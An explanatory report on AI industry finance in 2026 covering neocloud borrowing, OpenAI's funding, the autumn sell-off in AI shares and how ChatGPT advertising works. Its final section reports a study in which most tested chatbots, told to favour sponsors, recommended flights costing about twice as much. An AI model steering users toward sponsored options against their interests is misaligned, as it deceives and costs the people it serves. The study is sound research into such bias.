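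CoreWeave can still borrow cheaply against a strong customer's contract. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reports that in early December lenders competed to provide a six-year loan of $4.35 billion at about three percentage points above the reference rate. The loan is secured by the chips it pays for, which serve a contract with Meta, so the lenders mainly need Meta to keep paying. CoreWeave's other creditors have no claim on those chips until this loan is repaid, so borrowing this way can make its unsecured bonds riskier.

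CoreWeave co-founder Brian Venturo bought $30 million of the company's bonds and plans to hold them until they mature. This is weak evidence that the company is safe, because he has sold more than $1.2 billion of its shares since it went public in 2025.

### OpenAI's smaller funding round

In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late November it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still having difficulty, according to TechCentral.ie. Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار* reports that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion on 6 November and was having trouble raising the remaining $9 billion.

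Investors are still backing OpenAI. Even the lower valuation is 50% above its valuation in early 2026. The company cut $10 billion from the round, which is about as much as it loses in a quarter, and it already has more than $130 billion.

The round is more worrying as a sign of how much OpenAI could raise later. The full $20 billion would cover only half of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. The company has no official credit rating, which makes cheap loans hard to get. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of OpenAI's main backers, fell by 14% in a day in late November, partly because investors feared that OpenAI would struggle to raise money. A weaker SoftBank would find it harder to invest in OpenAI again.

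### The risk to banks, pension funds and insurers

Central banks worry less about banks than about other investors. Euro-area banks had promised €24.3 billion of financing to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain by June 2026, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. This is small for Europe's banking system. ECB president Christine Lagarde wrote to members of the European Parliament in November that euro-area exposure to AI debt "remains low for now", and that a shock would reach the region mainly through falling share prices and trouble spreading between markets (Lagarde, 2026).

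Pension funds and insurers have more to lose. BIS officials warned in March that off-balance-sheet borrowing was increasing insurers' and private-credit funds' exposure to the hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). An insurer may own an Alphabet bond, a share in a private-credit fund that lends to data centres, and shares in Nvidia. These look like separate investments but could all lose value at once.

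In the spring the ECB simulated a severe shock to global private credit and found that euro-area institutions would suffer only limited direct losses, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could lose more when the shock spread to shares, risky bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies.

Investment funds can make such losses worse. If investors withdraw their money, a fund may have to sell its bonds quickly, which lowers the price for other holders. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned in November that a sudden change of opinion about AI could cause such withdrawals and forced sales, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) found banks in a strong position to absorb shocks, though they could suffer through their links with these other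 investors.

### Whether the largest companies could do without lenders

Unlike CoreWeave and OpenAI, the hyperscalers could cut their spending to a level they can fund themselves. On Bank of America's figures, cutting their planned 2027 spending by only 14% would remove the whole shortfall. They would still spend about a trillion dollars, well above the 2026 level.

Amazon has recovered from negative free cash flow before. It had an outflow of $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and was generating cash again by 2025. This time it would need a larger adjustment. Cutting spending by about 20% would have balanced its cash flow over the past twelve months, but at the third-quarter rate it would need to cut by more than 40%. Alphabet would need a smaller cut, and its cash and securities would last about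 seven years at its third-quarter rate of outflow.

The companies could not make all these cuts at once, because they have already signed contracts for many future purchases. But they have enough profit and cash to make the cuts over a year or two without missing bond payments.

A slowdown in spending would protect the hyperscalers' lenders but hurt their suppliers. Chipmakers would sell less than they had planned, and neoclouds could lose their best customers. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. To save cash, Microsoft could let its contracts with CoreWeave expire and move the work to its own data centres.

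## Whether the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a bubble bursting

Investors lost much of their enthusiasm for AI companies during the autumn. In late November an index of chip shares stood more than 40% below its June record. It is harder to say whether a bubble burst, because nobody will know for years whether AI companies earn enough to justify the earlier prices.

### How to recognise a bubble in advance

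Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, thinks people use the word "bubble" too freely. In his prize lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He also said, as quoted by Alpha Architect, that there was no reliable evidence that falls in share prices are ever predictable. If a company has an even chance of being worth $200 a share or nothing, $100 is a fair price. Investors who pay it lose everything if the company fails, but they were not irrational and nobody could have predicted the loss.

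Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, turned this objection into a test. They looked for American industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. An industry that gained 150% would qualify if the market gained 40%, but not if the market gained 60%. They required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to leave out industries only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012, and counted a crash if an industry's share prices then fell by at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

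Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed. The table shows how often crashes followed run-ups of different sizes in the United States and in a sample of foreign markets.

| Gain over two years | US run-ups | Crashed | Foreign run-ups | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
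| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

A large run-up therefore makes a crash much more likely, but investors cannot tell from it when to sell. During the dot-com boom, American software shares met the test in March 1999, rose another 59% over the next 11 months and then fell 60%. Fama was also right about average returns. Two years after a run-up of 100%, the industries that crashed had lost 42% on average and the others had gained 46%, so the overall average was about zero.

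Run-ups that ended in a crash were more likely to be abrupt and to come with increasingly volatile prices and many companies issuing new shares. Sales growth did not help to identify them in the American data, so the chipmakers' rapid sales growth is little reassurance.

Richardson (2018) objected that large falls in price also predict crashes. Volatile shares are more likely to fall by 40% at some point, whatever they did before. Greenwood and colleagues found that run-ups still predicted crashes when they took volatility into account. If run-ups only reflected volatility, they should also have predicted further booms, and they did not. Richardson's other objection, that the sample is small, is harder to answer. Four of the 40 run-ups, for example, belong to the dot-com bubble, so they are not independent evidence.

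### From the June peak to 4 December

Chip shares peaked months before the rest of the market. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, rose 87.8% between April and June, its best quarter in records going back to 1994 (Axios, *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever*, 2026). It reached 14,461.79 on 18 June (FXEmpire), about twice its level at the end of 2025.

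The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index set its record high on 6 October. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, peaked the same day.

The selling became much heavier in the second half of November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 17 November, and Anthropic's shares began trading two days later. On 20 November Nvidia fell by 14% and the Nasdaq by 5.3%. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia had by then lost 47.5% of its market value since 6 October, or more than $2.5 trillion. Huang returned the following Monday, and the shares rose by 30% that day.

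On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, briefly stood 20% below its October record. A fall of that size usually defines a bear market, but only if it lasts until the close, as CNA pointed out. The market recovered most of the day's losses by then. The Nasdaq Composite closed only 0.6% lower (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

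AI shares then recovered for about a week, and by 3 December the chip index was roughly a fifth above its 25 November low. On 4 December the index fell 6.4% after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled and that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late. Nvidia lost 7.8%, and Oracle fell 9.5% to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

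At that Friday's close, the latest available, the chip index was about 35% below its June high but still up 32% for the year. The S&P 500 was about 7% below its October record and up almost 7% for the year.

### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They reached $115.10 on their first day and closed at $97.17, then fell to $73.85 on 25 November. By 4 December they had climbed to $126.00, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors. They rose 37% that week.

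Some of this movement may have little to do with AI. On the first day, an agreement that had stopped some shareholders from selling expired, making as many as 315 million shares available for trading. This may have contributed to the early fall, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. Later, investors expected funds that track the Nasdaq-100 to buy the shares once Anthropic joined the index.

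Owners of up to 303 million more shares can sell from 15 December. That is about 2% of the company and fewer shares than were traded on 30 November, so selling them would not necessarily cause another slump.

### Which parts of the industry crashed

The test gives different answers for different parts of the AI industry.

| Segment | Rise | Fall | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave more than quadrupled after its 2025 listing | About three-quarters | Large enough, but the companies are too few and too new |
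| Chipmakers | Index doubled in six months | 43% at worst, 35% by 4 December | A run-up, and a crash on daily prices only |
| Hyperscalers | No run-up as a group in early 2026 | Alphabet about 35%, Oracle about 60% | Probably not a bubble |
| AI laboratories | Anthropic listed only in November | 36% in six days, then a record | Impossible to apply |

Chipmakers are the closest case. Their index gained almost the required 100% in half a year, while the S&P 500 gained 9%, so the chipmaker index very probably met the threshold over two years. Its rise was also abrupt, one of the warning signs.

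Whether chip shares then crashed depends on how often one looks at prices. Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns, which miss a fall that reverses within the month. A 40% fall from the end of June would have taken the index to about 8,500. It closed at about 9,880 on 1 December, going by figures in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). By their method, the index had probably not crashed by the end of November, but a crash at any time until 2028 would still count.

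Hyperscalers' shares did not boom in 2026 as those of other AI companies did. According to Vanguard, AI companies other than hyperscalers returned 100% in the first half of the year, while the "Magnificent Seven", big technology companies including Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, lost 1%. Oracle's shares have fallen as far as many did in the dot-com crash, but one company's fall does not show that the whole industry has crashed.

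For the same reason, a list of AI shares that have fallen by 40% does not replicate the test. Suppose an industry has two companies worth $100 billion each. The first loses half its value and recovers, and then the second does the same. Both shares have crashed, but the industry has never been down by more than 25%. *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, by klementoninvesting, describes a later study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of individual American shares that boomed and then collapsed. The crash rates in that study would be a better comparison for CoreWeave or Oracle than those in the table above.

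### Competing explanations

Higher interest rates can greatly reduce the price of shares whose value depends on distant profits. Suppose a company will earn $3 a share next year and its profits will then grow by 5% a year for ever. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay $100 for the share ($3 divided by 3%, the difference between the return and the growth rate). One who wants 9% would pay $75. American inflation rose again in October, and by 4 December traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Derek Halpenny of MUFG, who blames higher rates for the loss of confidence, called Huang's return a "sideshow", The Irish Times reported.

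Interest rates do not explain the latest movements in AI shares. Between 25 November and 3 December the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.82% to 5.08%, yet AI shares recovered. On 4 December the yield fell to 5.02% and AI shares fell too, although some of the fall in the yield came from nervous investors buying government bonds. Higher rates probably made AI companies more vulnerable without determining when their shares would fall.

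Tariffs are a weaker explanation. President Trump proposed new ones on imports from 14 trading partners on 25 November, seven weeks after the Nasdaq began to fall. The proposal may have worsened that morning's losses, most of which had reversed by the close.

In the midterm elections earlier in the month, Democratic gains made stricter regulation more likely, and voters backed moratoriums on new data centres. Moratoriums would hurt companies that supply new data centres, but they could help the owners of existing ones by keeping computing power scarce. The neoclouds own existing data centres, yet their shares also fell heavily. Investors must therefore have worried more about the neoclouds' debts or their plans to expand.

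Nvidia's troubles explain some of the fall in its shares. They closed at $173.73 on the day before Huang resigned and later dropped as low as $125. If they closed near $125 on 20 November, their October record was about $238. On that estimate, they had lost around 27% before the resignation, though the scandal may already have affected the price, since Huang had admitted the affair by 8 November.

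The US Securities and Exchange Commission is also examining Nvidia's accounts, according to Reuters, and the company has found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, according to a Financial Times report listed in finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026). Investors sometimes treated these as problems for Nvidia alone. On 3 December its shares fell 0.8% while those of its rival AMD rose 7.2% and the chip index 3.9%, according to UDN's *美股收盤／費半大漲3.9% 資金轉向輝達之外晶片股 加密疑慮重挫比特幣*.

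Doubts about AI revenue fit the events of 4 December better. OpenAI's missed target hurt its suppliers' shares most. Oracle fell 9.5% and CoreWeave 12.2%, while Anthropic rose 4.1%. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, thought demand had probably shifted between laboratories rather than collapsed. But investors who fully believed this would have had less reason to sell shares in chipmakers, which can supply whichever laboratory wins. Nvidia's late accounts and worries about export controls also pushed down chip shares that day, so the effect of OpenAI's news is hard to isolate.

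Shares fell even at companies with good results. The server maker HPE raised its revenue forecast, but its shares fell by 16.3% on 24 November. Many AI shares had risen so quickly that investors needed little reason to take their profits. Micron's share price nearly quadrupled in three months and then fell by 53%, which still left it at almost twice its starting price.

No single cause explains the whole sell-off. The chip index peaked in June, long before the elections, the new tariffs or Huang's resignation, so the earlier rise in prices was probably an important cause. Worries about debt and revenue best explain why neoclouds and Oracle did so badly in the autumn.

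### A small bubble inside a larger one

James Mackintosh, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that nobody can yet tell whether a larger bubble around the whole of AI is also deflating, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026). The S&P 500's fall of 11.6% between 6 October and 20 November is worryingly close to its fall in the dot-com crash, when it lost nearly 15% from its peak to the end of 2000.

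The price record supports the first half of his view. Shares in chips and other infrastructure rose the most, and by 4 December the chip index had lost about 70% of its gain between the start of the year and its June high. But investors who bought in January were still well ahead, so only the spring and summer prices look like a bubble so far.

It is harder to judge whether the wider market is in a bubble, because its expected profits depend partly on AI spending. The S&P 500 trades at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2023, which does not look like a bubble. But those earnings include chipmakers' expected earnings from data centres. If the hyperscalers cut their orders, expected earnings would fall, and the same share prices would represent a higher multiple.

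Fortune (2026) reported in August on the related idea that AI produces a series of small bubbles as investors keep changing their minds about who will profit. Anthropic's rise during a week when Nvidia struggled fits this idea well, but so would almost any pattern of rises and falls. Investors correcting their mistakes may also be how markets are supposed to work.

### Share prices and spending plans

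Companies' plans changed much less than their share prices. In late October, three weeks after the Nasdaq's record, the four biggest spenders still planned capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 and expected to spend more in 2027. In November Nvidia raised its revenue outlook for 2027, and Micron said it had already sold 75% of what it could make that year.

Share prices can reasonably fall while order books are full. Investors may pay less for each dollar of expected earnings because they want a higher return, or because they expect orders to collapse after 2027.

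The hyperscalers' next results, early in 2027, should make it clearer whether the fall was a bubble bursting. A large cut in their budgets would suggest that shareholders had anticipated a slump. If the companies raise their spending to about a trillion dollars, as some analysts expect, the sell-off will have lowered AI companies' valuations without yet stopping data centre construction.

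## How advertising in chatbots works and what it earns

OpenAI's total revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, but its advertising revenue kept growing. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February, and by early December it reported annualised ad revenue of $3 billion, about 6% of its total.

### Why a chatbot company wants advertisers

The vast majority of ChatGPT's weekly users are on the free plan or Go, a cheap subscription, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Each answer costs OpenAI money to produce, and ads can offset some of this cost. For example, if an answer cost 0.3 cents, a free user who asked 1,000 questions a year would cost OpenAI $3. If one answer in ten carried an ad that earned 2.5 cents, the user would bring in $2.50, and OpenAI would lose 50 cents.

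Users also tell ChatGPT what they are thinking of buying. Dave Dugan, OpenAI's head of advertising sales, said in June that about 20% of questions have direct commercial intent, according to AdExchanger's *At Its First-Ever Cannes*. Many other questions come at an earlier stage of a purchase. Dugan gave the example of someone who asks when to take the family to the Alps, who may soon need flights and a hotel.

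Search engines sell fewer ads against questions like these. The web analytics firm Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that trigger ads in ChatGPT would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026). This gives OpenAI something new to sell. But advertisers may pay less to reach a person who is still deciding whether to travel than one who searches for a particular flight, because the undecided person is less likely to buy today.

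### One ad, from question to purchase

If a woman on the free plan asks ChatGPT to help her choose a mattress, OpenAI first has to decide whether she may see an ad. According to its help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI shows ads only on the Free and Go plans. It excludes anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18, based on things like the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. It also bars ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so the ads should stop if the woman starts describing treatment for her bad back.

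OpenAI's system then looks for a suitable ad by comparing the conversation with each ad's text and web page, and with "context hints", in which advertisers describe the conversations where their product would be relevant. A mattress maker might write "furnishing a first flat". Unlike search engine keywords, these hints do not have to match the user's words. They also do not guarantee that the ad will appear.

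The system can also use the woman's general location and language. If she has personalisation switched on, it can use her past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories of her and the ads she has clicked or hidden. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks users to choose before it personalises ads, but Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* says users have to switch personalisation off.

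Since August, advertisers have also been able to target particular customers by uploading their email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches with its own users, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. A shop could use this to reach people who bought a bed from it last year.

The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence answers. ChatGPT does not have access to the ad unless the user chooses to share it. The "sponsored" label has become easier to miss. Early ads came in a shaded box with the label at the top, but by October the box had gone and the label had moved to the side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*.

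### How advertisers bid and pay

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI does not publish its formula, but auctions of this kind usually work as follows:

score = bid per click × expected click rate

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's expected click rate

Suppose a mattress maker bids $3 a click and OpenAI expects 1% of viewers to click its ad, so the ad scores 3 cents. A furniture chain bids $5, but OpenAI expects only 0.5% of viewers to click, so its ad scores 2.5 cents. The mattress maker wins despite its lower bid and pays $2.50 a click, just enough to match the furniture chain's score.

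This method discourages irrelevant ads, because an advertiser has to bid much more to win if few people click its ad. It also gives the mattress maker little reason to bid less than a click is worth to it, since a lower bid could make it lose but would not reduce the price if it won.

Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. They can also ask OpenAI to look for people likely to buy, and usually still pay by the click. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5. At $4 a click, OpenAI earns $25 from a thousand views if about one view in 160 leads to a click.

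When ChatGPT ads launched, advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land (2026). The price fell to $25 within weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. In May, OpenAI let businesses buy ads through its own website and pay by the click, which opened the market to smaller companies. By June, most of the spending was on pay-per-click ads.

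### What the advertiser learns and what the user can switch off

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views, clicks and the amount spent. In November it added estimates of how many different people saw an ad and how often, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Advertisers do not receive users' names, email addresses or conversations.

Advertisers can still learn something about a user who clicks. The mattress maker could use one link for ads aimed at people furnishing a first flat and another for ads aimed at hotel owners. If the woman arrives through the first link, the company can guess what she was discussing. If she then buys a mattress, a pixel, which is a piece of code on the company's website, can report the sale to OpenAI. The report shows the advertiser whether its ads work and helps OpenAI choose future ads.

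Users have several ways to limit ads, but most of them leave the ads in place or come at a price.

| Choice | Do the ads stop? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off personalisation | No | OpenAI still uses the current conversation |
| Exclude past chats and memory | No | Ads depend more on the current conversation |
| Delete advertising data | No | OpenAI stops using the old data and removes it within about 30 days |
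| Use a temporary chat | Yes, in that chat | ChatGPT does not use or update its memory |
| Choose the free plan without ads | Yes | Fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation |
| Upgrade to Plus or Pro | Yes | The user pays more |

ChatGPT's free plan has an ad-free option, but Go subscribers can use it only by giving up Go. They therefore pay for ChatGPT and still see ads.

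OpenAI's written policies still include its main promises about answers and private conversations, but the company has loosened some of its other terms. The February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), limited the test to logged-in adults and promised safeguards against narrow targeting. OpenAI now also shows ads to people who are not logged in and lets advertisers upload customer lists.

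European rules are stricter. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. On 31 August the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under its Digital Services Act, and gave OpenAI four months to comply with extra duties, including keeping a public archive of ads, so outsiders should soon be able to see who advertises to Europeans in ChatGPT.

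### Visual ads and Sponsored Agents

In October OpenAI began testing a more visual ad format in the United States. When a user asks ChatGPT to create an image, several pictures from one advertiser appear while the user waits and disappear when the image is ready. This lets OpenAI show more ads without adding any to its written answers.

Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI announced in September, are a bigger change. An ordinary ad leads to the advertiser's website. With a Sponsored Agent, a user who clicks a button such as "Chat with us" enters a separate chat inside ChatGPT that carries the advertiser's brand. The advertiser chooses the information the agent relies on, such as its product list or help pages. A furniture company's agent can explain which sofa would fit a small room, but the company has no obvious reason to let it recommend a rival's sofa.

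Different privacy terms apply in these chats because an advertiser can read whatever a user sends to it directly. If the woman who asked about mattresses tells the mattress maker's agent her budget, the company can see it, which it couldn't if she had told only ChatGPT.

The furniture retailer Wayfair is testing the format on a small scale, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*. Farhad Divecha, who runs the advertising agency Accuracast, compared it to Meta's ads that open a WhatsApp conversation with a business. But retailers also want customers to visit their own websites, where they can collect data and sell other products. By November eligible businesses outside the United States could create agents too, and those that met OpenAI's advertising rules could promote them in paid campaigns.

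### Growth since the launch

| Date in 2026 | Annualised advertising revenue | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Launch | United States |
| Late March | $100 million | United States |
| 31 August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries |
| October | No figure announced | 89 countries |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | About 90 countries |
| 30 November | $3 billion | About 90 countries |

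The last figure is the weakest. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said on 3 December that it came from Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*. She added that it would take time for $3 billion to become the normal annual rate. OpenAI earned about $8.2 million from ads on Cyber Monday, compared with about $5.5 million per day earlier in November. That earlier rate was still twice the rate at the end of August.

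OpenAI will still miss its original target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and stays at an annual rate of $2 billion to $3 billion through December, OpenAI will collect between $0.8 billion and $1 billion for the year, less than half its target.

The number of advertisers has grown even faster than revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports a rise from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. But the October figure includes everyone who had ever run an ad. Dan Salmon of the investment research firm New Street Research estimated that about 60,000 were active in early October, which suggests that many had tried advertising on ChatGPT and stopped. If annualised revenue was then about $1.5 billion,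 the average active advertiser was spending around $25,000 a year.

Many advertisers are still unsure that the ads pay. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that several agencies said in August they were not seeing results. A few days later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) cited an online retailer that had made $3 of sales for each dollar it spent on ads. OpenAI chose this example, yet the retailer may have lost money. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it earned 90 cents for each dollar of advertising and lost 10 cents. It would make a profit only if its margins were higher or enough of those customers bought again.

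### Revenue per user

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. At $3 billion a year, advertising brings in $2.50 a year per user, or about five cents a week. At the pre-holiday rate, it brings in $1.67 a year per user.

Meta earned about $196 billion from advertising in 2025, or about $55 for each of the around 3.6 billion people who used its apps each day. That is 22 times the figure for ChatGPT, though the true gap is somewhat smaller because Meta counts daily users and OpenAI counts weekly ones. Google does not publish a comparable user count, but it sells more than $80 billion of ads a quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. At that rate it takes in $3 billion in about three and a half days.

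ChatGPT's ads are less than a year old, and OpenAI can show many more of them. If every advertiser paid $25 per thousand views, OpenAI would earn $2.50 per user a year by showing each user only 100 ads, or about two a week. OpenAI can't as easily change where its users live. India and Brazil are among the three countries with the most ChatGPT visitors, and advertisers pay much less to reach people in poorer countries. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada but less than $6 per user in Asia and the Pacific.

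To cover OpenAI's losses, advertising would have to earn about $45 billion a year, or $37 per weekly user. The company's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, which comes to about $44 billion over a year, and advertising was already bringing in roughly $1 billion a year. At $25 per thousand views, $37 per user would require showing each user about four ads a day, but Plus and Pro subscribers see none. If selling and running the extra ads cost 20 cents of each new dollar, OpenAI would need about $46 per user, not far below what Meta earns per user.

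OpenAI's own target is higher, at $100 billion a year by 2030. To reach it, advertising revenue would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year for four years from its Cyber Monday rate. The target works out to $83 a year per user with 1.2 billion users, or $42 with twice as many. Meta took 17 years to pass $100 billion a year, although it had to build its audience over that time and OpenAI already has one.

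Shopping by AI agents could make the target harder to reach. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* cites an estimate that agents will help with $3.35 trillion of consumer spending in 2030, up from $944 billion in 2026. If agents choose products for people, fewer people will see ads for them. OpenAI could charge sellers a commission instead, but it has had to rethink shopping in ChatGPT after slow adoption and problems with transactions.

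### What other companies do

Google shows ads in the AI summaries above its search results and in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Google has more to lose than OpenAI because these answers replace search results pages that already make money. Suppose 1,000 searches for running shoes used to produce 100 clicks on ads at $2 each, or $200. If AI answers satisfy some of those people and the ads get only 60 clicks, Google earns $120. To make up the difference, it would have to charge $3.33 a click or attract two-thirds more searches.

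Google said in 2025 that searches with AI summaries earned about as much as those without. Its advertising growth was disappointing in the third quarter of 2026, which may be because AI answers earn less or because some people are taking their questions to ChatGPT instead.

Meta can profit from a chatbot without putting ads in it. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see an ad for boots. Meta excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and it initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Elsewhere, users of the assistant could not opt out. Meta already has millions of advertisers and space to show their ads, so even slightly better targeting could be worth a lot. A 2% rise in Meta's advertising revenue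 would add about $4 billion a year, more than ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at their Cyber Monday rate.

Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023. Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing them in late 2024 but was phasing them out by February 2026 because its executives worried that users would stop trusting its answers.

Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and attacked chatbot advertising in its first Super Bowl commercials. It gives up little revenue by refusing ads for now, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned $2.50 a year from each, ads would bring in $250 million, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

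## How advertising changes what an AI company has reason to do

Subscribers pay for a chatbot because it is useful, while advertisers pay to put products in front of people who may buy them. dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, calls the advertiser a second customer, and the one with the real money. Subscribers and advertisers usually want the same thing, since a useless chatbot would have no users to see the ads. Their interests conflict when the best answer would send the user to a company that does not advertise, or persuade them not to buy anything.

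Google's founders made a similar argument before they sold any ads. In their 1998 paper on the search engine, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that this result would be hard to justify to phone companies that were buying ads. Google began selling ads two years later and still became the world's most popular search engine, so either the bias was small or most users did not mind it.

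### When a biased answer pays

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy. One model costs $200. Another is no better and costs $300, but its maker pays the chatbot's owner $6 for each sale. If the chatbot recommends the dearer one and the user buys it, the owner gains $6 and the user loses $100. The owner also risks losing the user:

expected loss = chance the user notices × chance that a user who notices leaves × future profit from that user

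The biased answer pays if the expected loss is less than $6.

| Situation | Chance of noticing | Chance of leaving | Future profit | Expected loss | Does bias pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user, bias hard to spot | 10% | 50% | $20 | $1.00 | Yes |
| Free user, obvious bias, good rivals | 80% | 75% | $20 | $12.00 | No |
| Free user, obvious bias, no good rival | 80% | 10% | $20 | $1.60 | Yes |
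| Subscriber, bias hard to spot | 10% | 50% | $200 | $10.00 | No |

ChatGPT has rivals. Claude carries no ads, and in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). But a user who leaves ChatGPT loses the memories it has saved about them.

Public exposure can matter more than what each user notices. Suppose the chatbot has 10 million free users and gives a million of them the biased answer. On the figures in the first row, the owner gains $5 million. If there is also a 10% chance that an employee or journalist reveals the practice, and half of all users then leave, the owner's expected loss rises by $10 million. Honesty is then more profitable, even though few users could have spotted the bias themselves.

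Honest answers can make the ads below them less valuable. Alex Yip of the analytics company AppsFlyer said in AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were* that a paid placement might not appeal to users once the model has established the best options and prices.

### Biased answers

A company could bias a chatbot by training it to favour sponsors, by giving it sponsors' web pages to read, or by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that the chatbot reads before the user's message. Researchers have mostly tested the last method because it doesn't require access to the model's training.

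In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require them to favour those airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

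To see what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted a formula to the choices:

model's utility = β × (value − price) / customer's wealth + γ × (base profit + commission rate × price)

Here β is the weight the model gives to the customer and γ is the weight it gives to the company. Suppose the flights cost $1,300 and $600. The extra $700 is half the wealth of a customer who has $1,400, but only 0.35% of the wealth of one who has $200,000. At a 20% commission, the company earns $260 from the more expensive flight. Most models took account of the customer's wealth but responded less consistently to the commission. They seemed to favour sponsors because of the instruction, regardless of the size of the commission.

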